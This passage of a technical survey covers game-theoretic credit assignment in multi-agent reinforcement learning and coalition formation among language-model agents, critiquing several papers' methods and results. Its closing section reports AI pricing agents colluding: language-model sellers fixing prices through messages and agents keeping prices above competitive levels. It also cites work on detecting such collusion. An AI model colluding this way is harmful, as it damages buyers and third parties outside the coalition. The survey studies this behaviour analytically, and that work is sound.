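Let ξ be the largest excess. The program adds a multiple of it to the usual Q-learning target for the team:

R + γ Σ_i max Q_i(s′, a′_i) + λξ.

Suppose the credits in Game 2 are (40, 10, 10). A and B could earn 60 together but receive 50, so the gap ξ is 10. If λ is 0.1, the target rises from 60 to 61. Higher credits narrow the gap, but the credits then add up to more than the team earns.

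The program adjusts the weight λ as it learns. In the constrained-learning method that Li and colleagues adapted, this weight rises as long as the constraint is violated. In their published pseudocode, however, λ falls whenever ξ is positive, so the correction weakens when a coalition receives too little.

The rule also considers only the largest excess, while the nucleolus then minimises the next largest, and so on. In Game 1, the largest excess, excluding that of the grand coalition, can be no lower than −30. The divisions (60, 30, 30), (50, 40, 30) and (40, 50, 30) all achieve this, but only (50, 40, 30) is the nucleolus.

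The estimates of coalition worth have the same weakness as SQDDPG's. The network receives the actions of coalition C's members and placeholders for the other agents, but those agents were present when the team earned the reward. Training compares the total reward with the sum of the estimates for the current coalitions, so it does not determine how much each coalition contributed.

Li and colleagues state that the agents' best actions also produce the best coalition structure. This follows almost directly from the model, in which actions determine coalitions. The program therefore doesn't need to search separately for the best structure, which helps because even six agents can form 203 structures.

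They also state that learning converges to the optimal credits if, in every state, the agents' largest weights add up to at most 1/(γ + λ). An agent's weight is its share of the team's value, so the weights for any joint action must add up to 1. The condition can therefore hold only if γ + λ is at most 1. With γ at 0.99, as in the SHAQ experiments, λ could be at most 0.01, so the excess would have very little influence. In the paper's introduction, they claim only a local optimum. Li and colleagues assume without proof that their state-by-state nucleolus is unique and lies in the core whenever a core exists.

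### Results in Predator-Prey and StarCraft

In Predator-Prey, eight predators hunted four prey. Each capture required at least two predators and earned the team 10 points. The new method learned quickly, but QMIX had the best final result, taking about 25 turns to catch the prey. VDN learned quickly and steadily, but its final results were moderate.

The new method did better in StarCraft. The table gives approximate final win rates in percent.

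| Battle | Nucleolus | Weighted QMIX | QMIX | VDN | SHAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | near 100 | near 100 | 80 | 85 | 45 |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | near 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 | at most 60 |
| 5 marines against 6 | near 100 | at most 40 | near 100 | at most 40 | 70 |
| 8 marines against 9 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
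| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | over 90 | at most 20 | at most 20 | 80 | at most 20 |

The new method clearly beats every rival only in the last two battles. VDN, the simplest method, which uses no coalitions, comes second in both. Training lasted 0.5 to 2.5 million steps, compared with 2 to 5 million in the original SHAQ experiments, so methods that learn more slowly might have caught up with more training.

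Li and colleagues attribute the gains to small coalitions and illustrate them with snapshots from three battles. In the last battle in the table, two zealots drew most of the enemy's fire while two other pairs attacked smaller groups. Agents trained with VDN may also have learned this sensible division of labour, but Li and colleagues did not check, and they did not test their networks without the excess term. The results show that the whole algorithm works well in these battles, but not that the nucleolus is the reason.

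### One signal for every agent

SHAQ and the nucleolus method estimate the value of each action and choose the best. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust action probabilities directly. After the agents act, the program calculates the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the joint action was than the average under the current policies. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. MAPPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, gives every agent the same advantage.

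Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, argue that this can punish an agent for a partner's mistake. In a game that corresponds to one of their examples, robots A and B each go north or south. The team earns 20 if A goes north and B goes south, and nothing otherwise. At first each robot chooses at random with equal probabilities, so the average payoff is 5.

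If both robots go north, the team earns 0 and the advantage is −5. A shared signal makes both less likely to go north again, even though A made the right choice. When A goes north and B chooses at random, the team averages 10, which is 5 above the usual average.

Ji and colleagues' method, CORA, uses such comparisons for every coalition it considers. The advantage of coalition C is

A_C = E[ Q(s, a_C, others' actions) ] − V(s),

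where the members of C repeat the actions they just took and the others act according to their current policies. This settles what outsiders do, the question that von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with the minimax rule. When both robots go north, A alone has an advantage of 5, B alone has −5, and the two together have −5.

CORA then divides the joint advantage in the same way as a payoff. The credits A_i must add up to A_N, and each coalition should receive at least A_C. Often no division meets all these conditions, so the program allows every coalition to fall short by up to ε and makes ε as small as possible:

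minimise ε + c × (variance of the credits),
subject to Σ_{i∈N} A_i = A_N, ε ≥ 0, and Σ_{i∈C} A_i ≥ A_C − ε for each coalition C.

The constant c is 0.01 in the experiments. The variance term discourages divisions that give all the credit to one agent. For the two robots, the conditions are A_A ≥ 5 − ε, A_B ≥ −5 − ε and A_A + A_B = −5. Adding the two inequalities gives −5 ≥ −2ε, so ε must be at least 2.5. When ε is 2.5, A receives 2.5 and B receives −7.5.

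| A goes | B goes | Payoff | Shared advantage, each | CORA credit for A | CORA credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | South | 20 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| North | North | 0 | −5 | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| South | South | 0 | −5 | −7.5 | 2.5 |
| South | North | 0 | −5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The shared signal is less misleading than a single case suggests. When A goes north, the shared signal is equally likely to be 15 or −5, which averages 5. CORA gives A 7.5 or 2.5, which also averages 5. A learns to go north in the long run from either signal, but CORA's is much less noisy, which matters when each update relies on few samples. Ji and colleagues do not prove that the averages stay correct with more agents.

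This game also can't show whether the core is better than the Shapley value, because both give the same credits. They differ in Ji and colleagues' three-agent example, where the joint action has just scored −2. Agents 2 and 3 would have scored 5 if they had repeated their actions while agent 1 acted as usual. The corresponding score is 1 for agents 1 and 2, and 0 for agents 1 and 3. For agents 1, 2 and 3 individually, the scores are −1, −2 and −2.

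| Signal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agents 2 and 3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| COMA | −7 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Shapley value | −1.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Core with the smallest ε | −3.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

Only the core credits encourage agents 2 and 3 to repeat their promising combination. Ji and colleagues give a solution with an ε of 4 and credits of −4, 1 and 1, which meets the conditions, but the smallest possible ε is 3.33.

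This approach also avoids the 2019 theory's mistake about convexity. Ji and colleagues point out that games in training may not be convex and may have no core, so they look for the division closest to the core.

### CORA in training

At each step in a batch of experience, CORA samples coalitions. It estimates each coalition's advantage by sampling 16 or 64 sets of actions for the agents outside it and averaging the results. A network may greatly overestimate the value of action combinations that were rare in its training, so CORA trains two networks and uses the lower estimate. It then solves the minimisation problem and updates each agent's policy with that agent's own credit.

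Ji and colleagues prove that an update of size α raises the logarithm of the probability of a coalition's actions by at least about α(A_C − ε). The proof assumes small updates and networks that can represent the credits. In the three-agent example, A_C − ε is 5 − 3.33 = 1.67 for agents 2 and 3, so their bound is positive. For agents 1 and 2 it is 1 − 3.33 = −2.33, so their actions may become less likely even though their advantage is positive. The bounds apply to the probability that agents repeat their actions, and do not guarantee that the team earns more.

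A second theorem shows that, as in Balcan and colleagues' work, a large enough sample of coalitions makes it very likely that the division satisfies most coalitions drawn from the same distribution. For five agents and a failure rate of 10%, the formula gives a sample of more than 1,600 coalitions, ignoring an unspecified constant. Five agents can form only 30 coalitions, excluding the empty and grand coalitions, so the theorem offers no practical guidance at this size.

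In most experiments the program sampled about half of all coalitions, which is 15 with five agents but 524,287 with twenty. A test with five agents suggests that smaller samples may be enough. Larger samples generally helped, mainly early in training, but sampling 10 or 15 of the 30 coalitions still gave competitive results.

Ji and colleagues compared CORA mainly with MAPPO and with HAPPO, which updates the agents one after another. They ran each configuration five or eight times and report the scores as graphs. CORA won more often than both methods in all five StarCraft battles and earned more reward in three football tasks. In another five tasks, several agents control the joints of one simulated body. CORA came first in four of these, and HAPPO was slightly better in the fifth. CORA also did best in randomly generated payoff tables with 5, 10 or 15 separate peaks, where learners can easily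 settle on a lower peak.

These results support giving agents individual credit instead of one shared signal. They are weaker evidence for using the core in particular, because Ji and colleagues do not describe a comparison with a method that calculates Shapley values from the same coalition advantages. The three-agent example suggests such a comparison could be informative.

### Teammates that nobody trained together

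All these algorithms train the whole team, but a rescue robot may have to work with unfamiliar robots from other manufacturers. Researchers call this ad hoc teamwork, or open ad hoc teamwork when the number of teammates can change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied one learner among unknown teammates in *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory*.

Wang and colleagues used a coalitional affinity game, a hedonic game in which each agent's benefit from a team is the sum of what it gets from each teammate. The agents cannot pay one another, so the game does not have transferable utility. The learner tries to act so that its current teammates would want to stay. The paper assumes that any two agents benefit equally from each other, and treats a team as stable when its members' total benefit is as high as possible. The learner can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise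 this total over time. The theory also gives a reason to estimate a team's value as a sum of terms for single agents and pairs, as an existing method does.

If agents could choose among several teams, stability would no longer be equivalent to having the highest total. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each get 5 from working together, as do agents 3 and 4, while agents 2 and 3 would each get 6 together. All other combinations are harmful. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives the highest total, but agents 2 and 3 would leave to work together. With transferable utility, agents 1 and 4 could each give their partner 1 unit, so agents 2 and 3 would each have 6 and no reason to leave.

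In the 2024 model, the environment determines who joins and leaves the team. An agent's preference for staying affects the learner's objective, but no teammate acts on that preference.

### Splitting the value of a mixed team

Caroline Wang and colleagues introduced a more general problem in which an engineer controls some of the agents in a team and the rest are unknown. Their algorithm, POAM, trains the controlled agents to predict what their teammates will do. Wang, Li and colleagues added rules based on the Shapley value to POAM in *Shapley Machine* (2025) and revised the theory in a 2026 successor.

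In the successor, Wang and colleagues split a team's value into cooperation among the controlled agents and teamwork that involves outsiders. They use the weighted sum of basic games from their discussion of superadditive games. If k_C is the weight of the basic game for a set of agents C, the value of the whole team is

Σ k_C over sets of controlled agents only + Σ k_C over sets with at least one outsider.

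Suppose the engineer controls A and B in Game 1, and C belongs to someone else. The jobs for A and B contribute 60 to the first part. The jobs for A and C contribute 40 to the second part and those for B and C contribute 20, for a total of 60. An engineer who ignored outsiders would account for only half of the team's 120. The second part also includes anything outsiders earn among themselves.

The split explains why training only the controlled agents together is not enough. The researchers choose the weights in advance rather than having the algorithm measure them, and their formula does not use the coalitions' earnings. Their reasons for this depend on how they interpret the linearity axiom.

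### Axioms as training rules

Wang and colleagues avoid estimating the worths of many coalitions by trying to make the learned values satisfy the Shapley axioms. They use efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Linearity is slightly stronger than additivity because it also covers weighted sums of games.

**Linearity** determines how the program looks ahead. The program can estimate a state's value from the next reward plus its estimate for the following state. It can also add up the actual rewards over n steps and then add its estimate for the state it reaches, which gives an n-step return. TD(λ), a standard technique, averages these returns with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each further step. Wang and colleagues assign one n-step return to each coalition, from smallest to largest. Three agents can form seven non-empty coalitions, so the longest return covers seven steps.

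Wang and colleagues link coalitions to numbers of steps by analogy. They argue that variance increases along both sequences, because larger coalitions need more varied experience and returns over more steps are noisier. This does not show that a particular coalition corresponds to a particular number of steps. In the 2025 version, coalitions of equal size shared a return, which would give three returns for three agents, but the experiments still used seven.

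With λ at 0.85, the weights fall from 0.15 for the first coalition to 0.07 for the sixth, and the seventh, the grand coalition, has a weight of 0.38. The program would use these seven weights for any three-agent task with the same λ. In Game 1, the true weights are zero for the single robots and for the grand coalition, because all the value comes from pairs.

**Efficiency** changes the rewards. Agent i receives the team's reward minus the part that the other agents' value estimates account for:

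R_i = R − Σ_{j≠i} [ V_j(s) − γV_j(s′) ].

Suppose the three robots work for one day and earn 120. If the estimates for B and C are 40 and 30, A's reward is 120 − 70 = 50, its Shapley value. If the estimates for B and C are 40 each, A's reward is also 40. Both divisions add up to 120, so the formula is as consistent with an equal split as with the Shapley value.

Because early estimates can be badly wrong, Wang and colleagues multiply the subtracted part by 0.01 in all the 2026 experiments. A would then receive 119.3, almost the entire team reward. A separate penalty pushes the values towards the correct total, but its weight is 0.01 or 0.001, compared with 0.5 for the errors in the agents' own values. With the larger weight, and ignoring the program's reward rescaling, training on this day would settle at about 113 per robot, or 340 in total, so the trained values can be far from efficient.

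**Symmetry** comes from all agents sharing one network, so relabelling the agents relabels their values. But the network also receives each agent's identity number, so it can still learn different values for two agents that contribute equally.

The formula subtracts the value estimates of all the other agents, so outsiders need estimates too. The program feeds an outsider's observations into the shared network under an unused identity number. It has access to these observations only during training.

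Wang and colleagues claim that the resulting values are Shapley values because only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms. But they train for only three axioms, efficiency, symmetry and linearity, and an equal split of the team's value also satisfies those. It violates only the dummy axiom, under which an agent that adds nothing receives nothing. Wang and colleagues take that axiom to be built into the basic games, but no training rule enforces it. If the town's only job needs just A and B, the three rules still allow C to receive a third of the credit. None of the rules depends on what a smaller coalition could earn, and without that information the program can't determine whether an agent contributes anything.

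### Dropping efficiency

The Banzhaf Machine omits the efficiency rule. It is named after the Banzhaf index, which averages an agent's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other agents, counting each coalition equally. In Game 2, A adds 60 to three of the four coalitions and averages 45, while B and C each add 60 to one and average 15. These averages total 75, although the robots earn only 60.

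The actual algorithm gives every agent the whole team reward, which would be 60 each in this game and also satisfies symmetry and linearity. In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues concede that the Banzhaf index is not the only rule with these two properties. In practice, the Banzhaf Machine is a shared-reward method with a limited TD(λ) lookahead, and the Shapley Machine differs from it by a small correction to the reward and a weak penalty.

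### Tests with unfamiliar teammates

In the 2025 experiments, the Shapley Machine outperformed POAM in Predator-Prey and in two StarCraft battles (three stalkers against five zealots, and five marines against six). It only matched POAM in the battles of eight marines against nine and ten against eleven.

For the 2026 tests, Wang and colleagues added their rules to POAM and to IPPO, a simpler method that does not predict teammates' behaviour. The teammates were agents trained in advance by five algorithms, including IPPO. The researchers trained each version five times, for 20 million steps per run, and averaged each run's results over 128 test episodes.

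With either base method, at least one of the two machines did best in every task. In the two largest battles, however, the Banzhaf Machine is identical to the base method, so one of the machines would do best there even if the new rules did not help. With ten marines and IPPO, the Shapley Machine did worse than the Banzhaf Machine, which is plain IPPO in that battle. In most other tasks, the Shapley Machine did better than the Banzhaf Machine or about as well.

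In a further test with teammates from new training runs of familiar algorithms, the Shapley version of POAM beat the other two versions everywhere except in the largest battle. When the teammates came from two algorithms not used in training, the Banzhaf version was as good or better in most tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the efficiency rule may make it harder to adapt to new kinds of agents.

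They also tested whether the number of coalitions is a good limit on how many steps the program should look ahead. Seven steps worked well in Predator-Prey, but so did some other limits. The battle with five marines is a weak test because, with λ at 0.85, the steps beyond the thirtieth have a combined weight below 1%, and limits of 31 and 70 steps gave almost the same results.

For larger teams, Wang and colleagues set the limit to the length of an episode. They justify this for eight marines by comparing 127 coalitions with 120 steps. But eight agents can form 255 non-empty coalitions, and 127 is the number for seven agents. Ten agents can form 1,023, not the 511 given in the paper.

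The Shapley Machine was also unstable in large teams. Each agent's reward depends on the value estimates of all the others, so errors add up as the team grows. Wang and colleagues limited how much the values could change in one update, which helped the POAM version but did not stabilise the IPPO version with ten marines. They used this limit only in large battles because it slowed learning in small ones.

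### How the guarantees compare

The methods give up different assumptions from the earlier work, and each introduces new ones.

| Method | Main theoretical result | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus Q-learning | Credits converge if the weights are small enough | The nucleolus keeps its classical properties in every state, and total rewards reveal what each coalition is worth |
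| CORA | A coalition's good actions become more likely if its advantage exceeds ε by enough | The networks can judge combinations of actions that agents rarely try |
| Affinity game | Stability amounts to the highest total benefit | Any two agents benefit equally from each other |
| Shapley Machine | A rule that treats relabelled agents alike satisfies symmetry | Looking further ahead can stand in for larger coalitions, and useless agents do not receive credit |

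The three methods that assign credit would also not discover what a group could earn by itself. Suppose A, B and C always work together in Game 1 and earn 120 a day, while B and C would earn 20 without A. The nucleolus method hides A's action when it estimates the worth of B and C, but every reward in its records is 120. CORA calculates the advantage of B and C with A acting as usual, so it is 0, as it is for every other coalition. The Shapley Machine makes no estimate for B and C as a pair.

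An engineer could find the missing number by running B and C in a simulator with A idle, as Garrido-Merchán's definition of a coalition's worth suggests. The robots may learn good policies without this number if the engineer owns all three, but a separate owner of B and C would need it to decide whether to accept A's terms.

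## Coalitions of language-model agents, 2025 to 2026

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers turn one into an agent by giving it instructions, a memory and tools, such as a web browser or a payment account. The agents in earlier sections could negotiate only through moves that engineers had built into their environment, but language-model agents can make offers, promises and threats in ordinary English. They usually don't learn while they negotiate, and they pursue a payoff because developers instruct them to.

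Language-model agents may also belong to different companies. SQDDPG, SHAQ and CORA all relied on a single trainer who collected the team's reward and assigned credit. Separate owners have no such trainer, so dividing their earnings requires payments that each owner can refuse. Garrido-Merchán considers the core the relevant test for a federation of independently owned agents, because it shows what each agent can insist on.

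### Payments between owners

*From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) points out that the members of a coalition can divide its worth only if they can transfer it to one another, for example as money. A researcher can tell an agent that it has earned 10 points and may give some away, but the points buy nothing and matter to the agent only as far as it follows the instruction to collect them. Money goes to the agent's owner. If both owners want profit and the sums are small compared with their wealth, a dollar is worth about the same to each, and transferable utility is a reasonable approximation.

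The approximation fails if payments are costly. Suppose two agents earn 60 together, the client pays the first agent, and a tenth of any payment between their platforms is lost. If the first agent passes on 20, its partner receives 18 and they have 58 in total. If it passes on 40, they have 56. The total depends on how they divide the money, so a single number can't describe what the pair is worth.

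Owners may also want things that can't be measured in a common unit. A hospital's agent might try to shorten a patient's wait while an insurer's agent tries to limit the cost of treatment. Garrido-Merchán describes this as a bargaining problem, the non-transferable counterpart of a cooperative game. The agents have to agree on one of the possible combinations of outcomes, because they can't first maximise a total and then share it.

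Payments also need enforcement. In Hughes and colleagues' games, the program carried out the contracts. Outside such games, the status of AI agents' contractual obligations is underdeveloped, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Until that changes, an agent's promise to pay is worth little unless its owner or a platform guarantees it.

### Negotiating prices with Shapley-Coop

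*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that helps self-interested language-model agents agree on payments. Its simplest test is a game with two agents in a locked room. If one pulls a lever, at a cost of 1, the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Together they gain 9. Neither can gain anything alone and their roles are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5, and the agent that leaves should pay the other 5.5.

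Before acting, each agent reasons in writing. It estimates roughly what the group could earn by cooperating and judges whether its planned action would help or harm the others. It then asks for a payment if the action would help, or offers one if it would harm. The agents exchange proposals in a fixed format that states the amount and the reason, and they accept, refuse or make a counter-offer. After the task, each agent reviews the record, calculates its contribution using a program, and negotiates a final division.

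The formula for this last calculation gives the agent's contribution to the full team, not its Shapley value, because it multiplies that contribution by Shapley's weights, which add up to 1. In the locked room, each agent would claim the whole gain of 9, and they would have to bargain the two claims down to half. As with SQDDPG, the record of a joint task also doesn't contain what the team would have earned without the agent.

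Hua and colleagues compared the full procedure with agents that could not negotiate, agents that negotiated without Shapley reasoning, and agents that used only the reasoning before the task. In the locked room, where all agents ran on DeepSeek-v3, those that could not negotiate always failed, and those that negotiated without Shapley reasoning succeeded only sometimes. Reasoning before the task was enough for cooperation, but whoever reached an agreement first could take too much. The full procedure led to nearly fair divisions.

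A second test was a battle in which four heroes had ten turns to defeat a boss. A hero earned 2 points for attacking but 0.5 for healing a teammate or taunting the boss to draw its next attack away from weaker heroes. The team would lose without enough healing and taunting. Hua and colleagues list the damage each hero did in three battles at each of three difficulty levels. By these totals, heroes with plain negotiation did too little damage to defeat the boss in any of their nine battles, while those with the full procedure did enough in eight of nine. In the three battles at the easiest level, heroes with plain negotiation taunted the boss once, and those with the full procedure did so 17 times.

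The heroes then divided a reward. The table shows how far, on average, their shares were from Hua and colleagues' target shares, in percentage points. The last column gives the same error for an equal split.

| Boss's health | Reasoning before the task only | Full procedure | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.26 | 0.45 | 2.81 |
| 2,500 | 3.13 | 1.59 | 1.75 |
| 3,000 | 1.95 | 0.88 | 1.45 |

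The full procedure came closest to the target shares at every level, though at the middle level it barely improved on giving every hero a quarter. The target shares are not Shapley values of the battle. At the easiest level, they equal each hero's average share of the damage dealt, health restored and damage blocked. This treats the contributions as additive, although the team needed all of them to win. The heroes could read these totals in the record, so the test mainly shows that the models can divide a reward in proportion to visible figures.

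In the third test, agents played six roles in a simulated software company and divided the reward for each of two small programs. Hua and colleagues compared each share with a range calculated from that role's code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Seven of the twelve shares fell within their range. For a body-mass calculator, the technology chief and the programmer each received 25%, which was above the technology chief's maximum of 11.7% and below the programmer's minimum of 30.9%. Some agents bargained hard; the programmer, for example, asked for 40% of the reward for a drawing program, arguing that no app would exist without it, but settled for 35%. Hua and colleagues did not run the other methods on this task.

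The rewards in all three tests were points or percentages with no monetary value. The models could work out a plausible price and change their plans in response to an offer, but the tests do not show how they would bargain with an owner's money. All the agents belonged to one team from the start, so none could take a better offer elsewhere.

### Choosing partners without dividing the earnings

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied which teams language-model agents would form. They used a hedonic game, so each agent ranked the possible coalitions by their members and couldn't offer a reluctant partner a larger share of the earnings. Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg introduced hedonic games in 1980. Suppose one agent earns 50 alone, another earns 10, and they would earn 80 together. If they must split the 80 equally, the first agent gets 40 and prefers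 to work alone. With transferable utility, they could agree on 60 and 20, and both would gain.

In Guo and colleagues' model, each agent has a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A coalition can use its best member in each subject, but it also has to pay a coordination cost:

v(S) = (best mathematics + best facts + best logic)/3 − 0.15 × |S|^1.3.

The exponent makes the cost grow faster than the coalition's size. Each member counts an equal share of v(S) as its own payoff. In the worked example, the three agents' scores are (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76).

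| Coalition | Average of best scores | Coordination cost | Worth | Worth per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

When agent 3 joins the pair, the average of the best scores rises by 0.12, but the coordination cost rises by 0.26. The coalition's worth falls from 0.21 to 0.07, although agent 3 alone is worth 0.34. The game is therefore not superadditive, and the grand coalition is a poor choice. Guo and colleagues use the example to explain why agents form small coalitions.

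By the same formula, however, even the pair should not form, because agent 1 gets 0.31 alone and 0.10 in the pair. This would hold even with no penalty for coordination, since the pair's average of 0.58 would give each member 0.29, while agent 1 would get 0.46 alone. The formula measures the quality of one answer, and the members share the credit for it, so a joint answer must be much better than an agent's own before joining is worthwhile.

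Guo and colleagues, like Cohen, look for Nash-stable structures, in which no agent wants to move on its own. Some of their games have no such structure. In one example, a strong agent is worth 0.85 alone, a weak one 0.25, and the two together 0.63, or 0.32 each. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving, so neither arrangement is stable. Nash stability lets the weak agent join without the strong one's permission. Under the core, a new coalition forms only if all its members gain, so the two would stay apart.

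The paper proves that a stable structure exists if every move that benefits the agent making it also raises the total worth of all coalitions. The total can't rise forever, so agents that move one at a time must eventually stop. The proof also requires each agent's error in judging a coalition's worth per member to be below δ/2, where δ is a lower bound on the difference between any two unequal worths per member. In the experiments δ was about 0.08, so the error had to be below 0.04, but the estimated error was 0.14 to 0.22 for the models used. The theorem, including its limit on the number of rounds, therefore does not cover those models.

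A second theorem gives a minimum probability of stability that depends on how often an agent repeats its answer to the same question. Guo and colleagues calculate a minimum of 35% for the experiments, but one factor in this figure, 0.90, is the observed share of consistent runs that became stable. Using the theoretical minimum for that factor would give about 14%.

### What the models chose

Guo and colleagues tested a prompt against simpler methods. The prompt guides an agent through five steps: list the members' skills, look for gaps, estimate performance, estimate coordination costs and state a preference. The experiments used six agents, two each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each of 2,400 runs, the agents received a question and could change coalitions one at a time for up to 30 rounds.

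| Method | Runs that ended in a stable structure | Same preference when asked again | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random coalitions | 28.3% | – | 58% |
| Join the coalition with the highest worth per member | 52.1% | 71% | 69% |
| Ask for a preference directly | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 79% | 77% |
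| Five-step prompt | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

Guo and colleagues judged stability by asking each agent whether it would prefer another coalition. By their formula, however, the only stable structure was six agents working separately, because each was worth between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and no pair could give a member more than 0.20. The coalitions that formed with the five-step prompt had 2.1 members on average. The 73.2% is the share of runs in which the agents were content to stay, even though, by the formula, they would have gained by leaving.

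The higher accuracy is better evidence that the prompt is useful, because accuracy does not depend on the formula. Mixed teams were also more accurate (81%) than teams of a single model (68% to 76%). But stability may be harder to reach in larger groups, since the share of stable runs fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

### Can the reward pay every member?

*Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) proposes a network in which organisations such as clinics, hospitals and insurers make their agents available for each other's tasks. An agent that can't complete a task alone searches its neighbours, then their neighbours, until it finds a coalition with all the necessary skills. Because the agents have different owners, the reward for the task must also be large enough to pay each member at least its computing and communication costs.

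This last condition requires only that the total reward cover the total cost, because the reward can then be divided to cover each member's cost. Yang and Zhu use it to test whether members want to stay, assuming that an agent outside the coalition earns nothing. That assumption suits a network with one task. With several tasks, an agent might have a better offer elsewhere, and an outsider with the same skills might offer to replace a member for less, as the two loaders do in Game 2. Yang and Zhu leave competing coalitions to future work.

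The simulation used a network of 40 nodes and a medical task with five stages, from reading a patient's forms to explaining the treatment. The task's reliability is the product of its stages' reliabilities, so if each stage were 90% reliable, the whole task would be 59% reliable. The search found a coalition of three nodes within two steps of the clinic. Its reward was 8.25 and its costs were 4.51, which left a surplus of 3.74 to divide. The algorithm chooses the feasible coalition that needs the least effort, so it may pass over one that costs more but leaves a larger surplus. In further simulations, agents with more skills needed fewer partners. The simulations used no language models, and the costs and rewards came from formulas.

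Messages between agents also cost money and take time. In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, Eslami (2026) puts a price on each agent and on each channel between two agents. Five agents need ten channels if they all talk to each other, but four if everyone reports to one of them. A program should use an agent or a channel only if it adds more value than its price. To choose agents, Eslami's program repeatedly adds the agent that contributes the most and stops when no remaining agent is worth its price.

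Eslami simulated 500 tasks with eight agents whose skills partly overlapped. The program achieved 99.5% of the best possible result with about two agents per task. Using all eight agents achieved 38.8%, mainly because the extra agents cost more than they added. The simulation included a cost for agents but not for the channels between them, and again used no language models.

The method works well when agents can replace each other but badly when they need each other. In Game 1, each robot earns nothing alone, so a program that adds one robot at a time would stop before choosing any, even though the three together earn 120. When Eslami gave particular pairs a bonus for working together, the result fell to as little as 66% of the best possible. Large errors in the estimated values reduced the result to 79%.

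Eslami's theorems assume that an agent never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, the opposite of convexity. An agent's Shapley value then lies between what it adds when it joins last and what it earns alone. For example, if any one of three agents can do a job worth 60, each adds 0 when it joins last, earns 60 alone, and has a Shapley value of 20. Eslami also states two guarantees for methods that choose agents step by step, but neither applies to the program in the simulation.

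Eslami leaves open whether such a game can have a nonempty core. For the grand coalition, the answer follows from the definitions. Every agent must receive at least what it could earn alone, but with diminishing contributions these amounts add up to more than the grand coalition earns. The core is therefore empty unless the agents' contributions are additive. This matters if the agents have separate owners, though a single owner who chooses the agents can ignore it.

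### Stable coalitions that harm outsiders

An outcome in the core gives every group of players at least what it could earn on its own, but it can still harm people outside the game. In the market of three firms from the second section, the firms earn 27 in total when they compete and 36 as a cartel, and the cartel is stable under some expectations about what happens after a firm leaves. The buyers aren't players in that game. When the cartel forms, the difference between what the goods are worth to the buyers and what they pay falls from 40.5 to 18, a loss of 22.5 compared with the firms' gain of 9.

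Hammond and colleagues classify this kind of outcome as collusion, which they define as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In their other two types of failure, agents don't cooperate, either because they fail to coordinate on a shared goal or because their goals conflict. A designer who only makes agents better at forming coalitions could therefore reduce those two failures but increase collusion.

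Some definitions of collusion require a secret agreement and an intention to cheat. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a simpler one, under which agents collude if they act to benefit jointly at a victim's expense. This definition suits software, whose intentions are hard to establish, and it suits cooperative games because a modeller can compare the coalition's gain with the victim's loss. A drawback, according to the paper, is that it leaves out communication between the colluders.

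Pricing programs may already collude without language models. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues say this strongly suggests the programs had learned to keep prices high.

Language models can openly agree on prices if they can communicate. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three sellers used their messages to fix a price of 15 from the first turn and spoke of avoiding price wars. In another, the sellers raised and matched prices, reaching 15 by the tenth turn.

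Models may also keep prices high without communicating. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports that copies of a small language model, instructed to pursue long-run profit but not trained for the task, set prices above the Nash equilibrium in markets with two sellers.

Firms can charge high prices without forming a stable cartel. Without a contract, each firm needs a reason not to undercut the others, such as the threat that they would cut their prices too. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) looked for such threats in the plans that pricing agents wrote for themselves. The final plans of 9 of 16 agents running on GPT-5.2 included a rule to match a rival's lower price, compared with 6 of 40 and 2 of 32 agents running on two smaller open models. The agents' measured reactions to a price cut were far weaker than a punishment would be. At least some of these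 high prices may therefore come from cautious or slow pricing, and a firm that undercut its rivals might keep the gain.

### Private channels in cooperative teams

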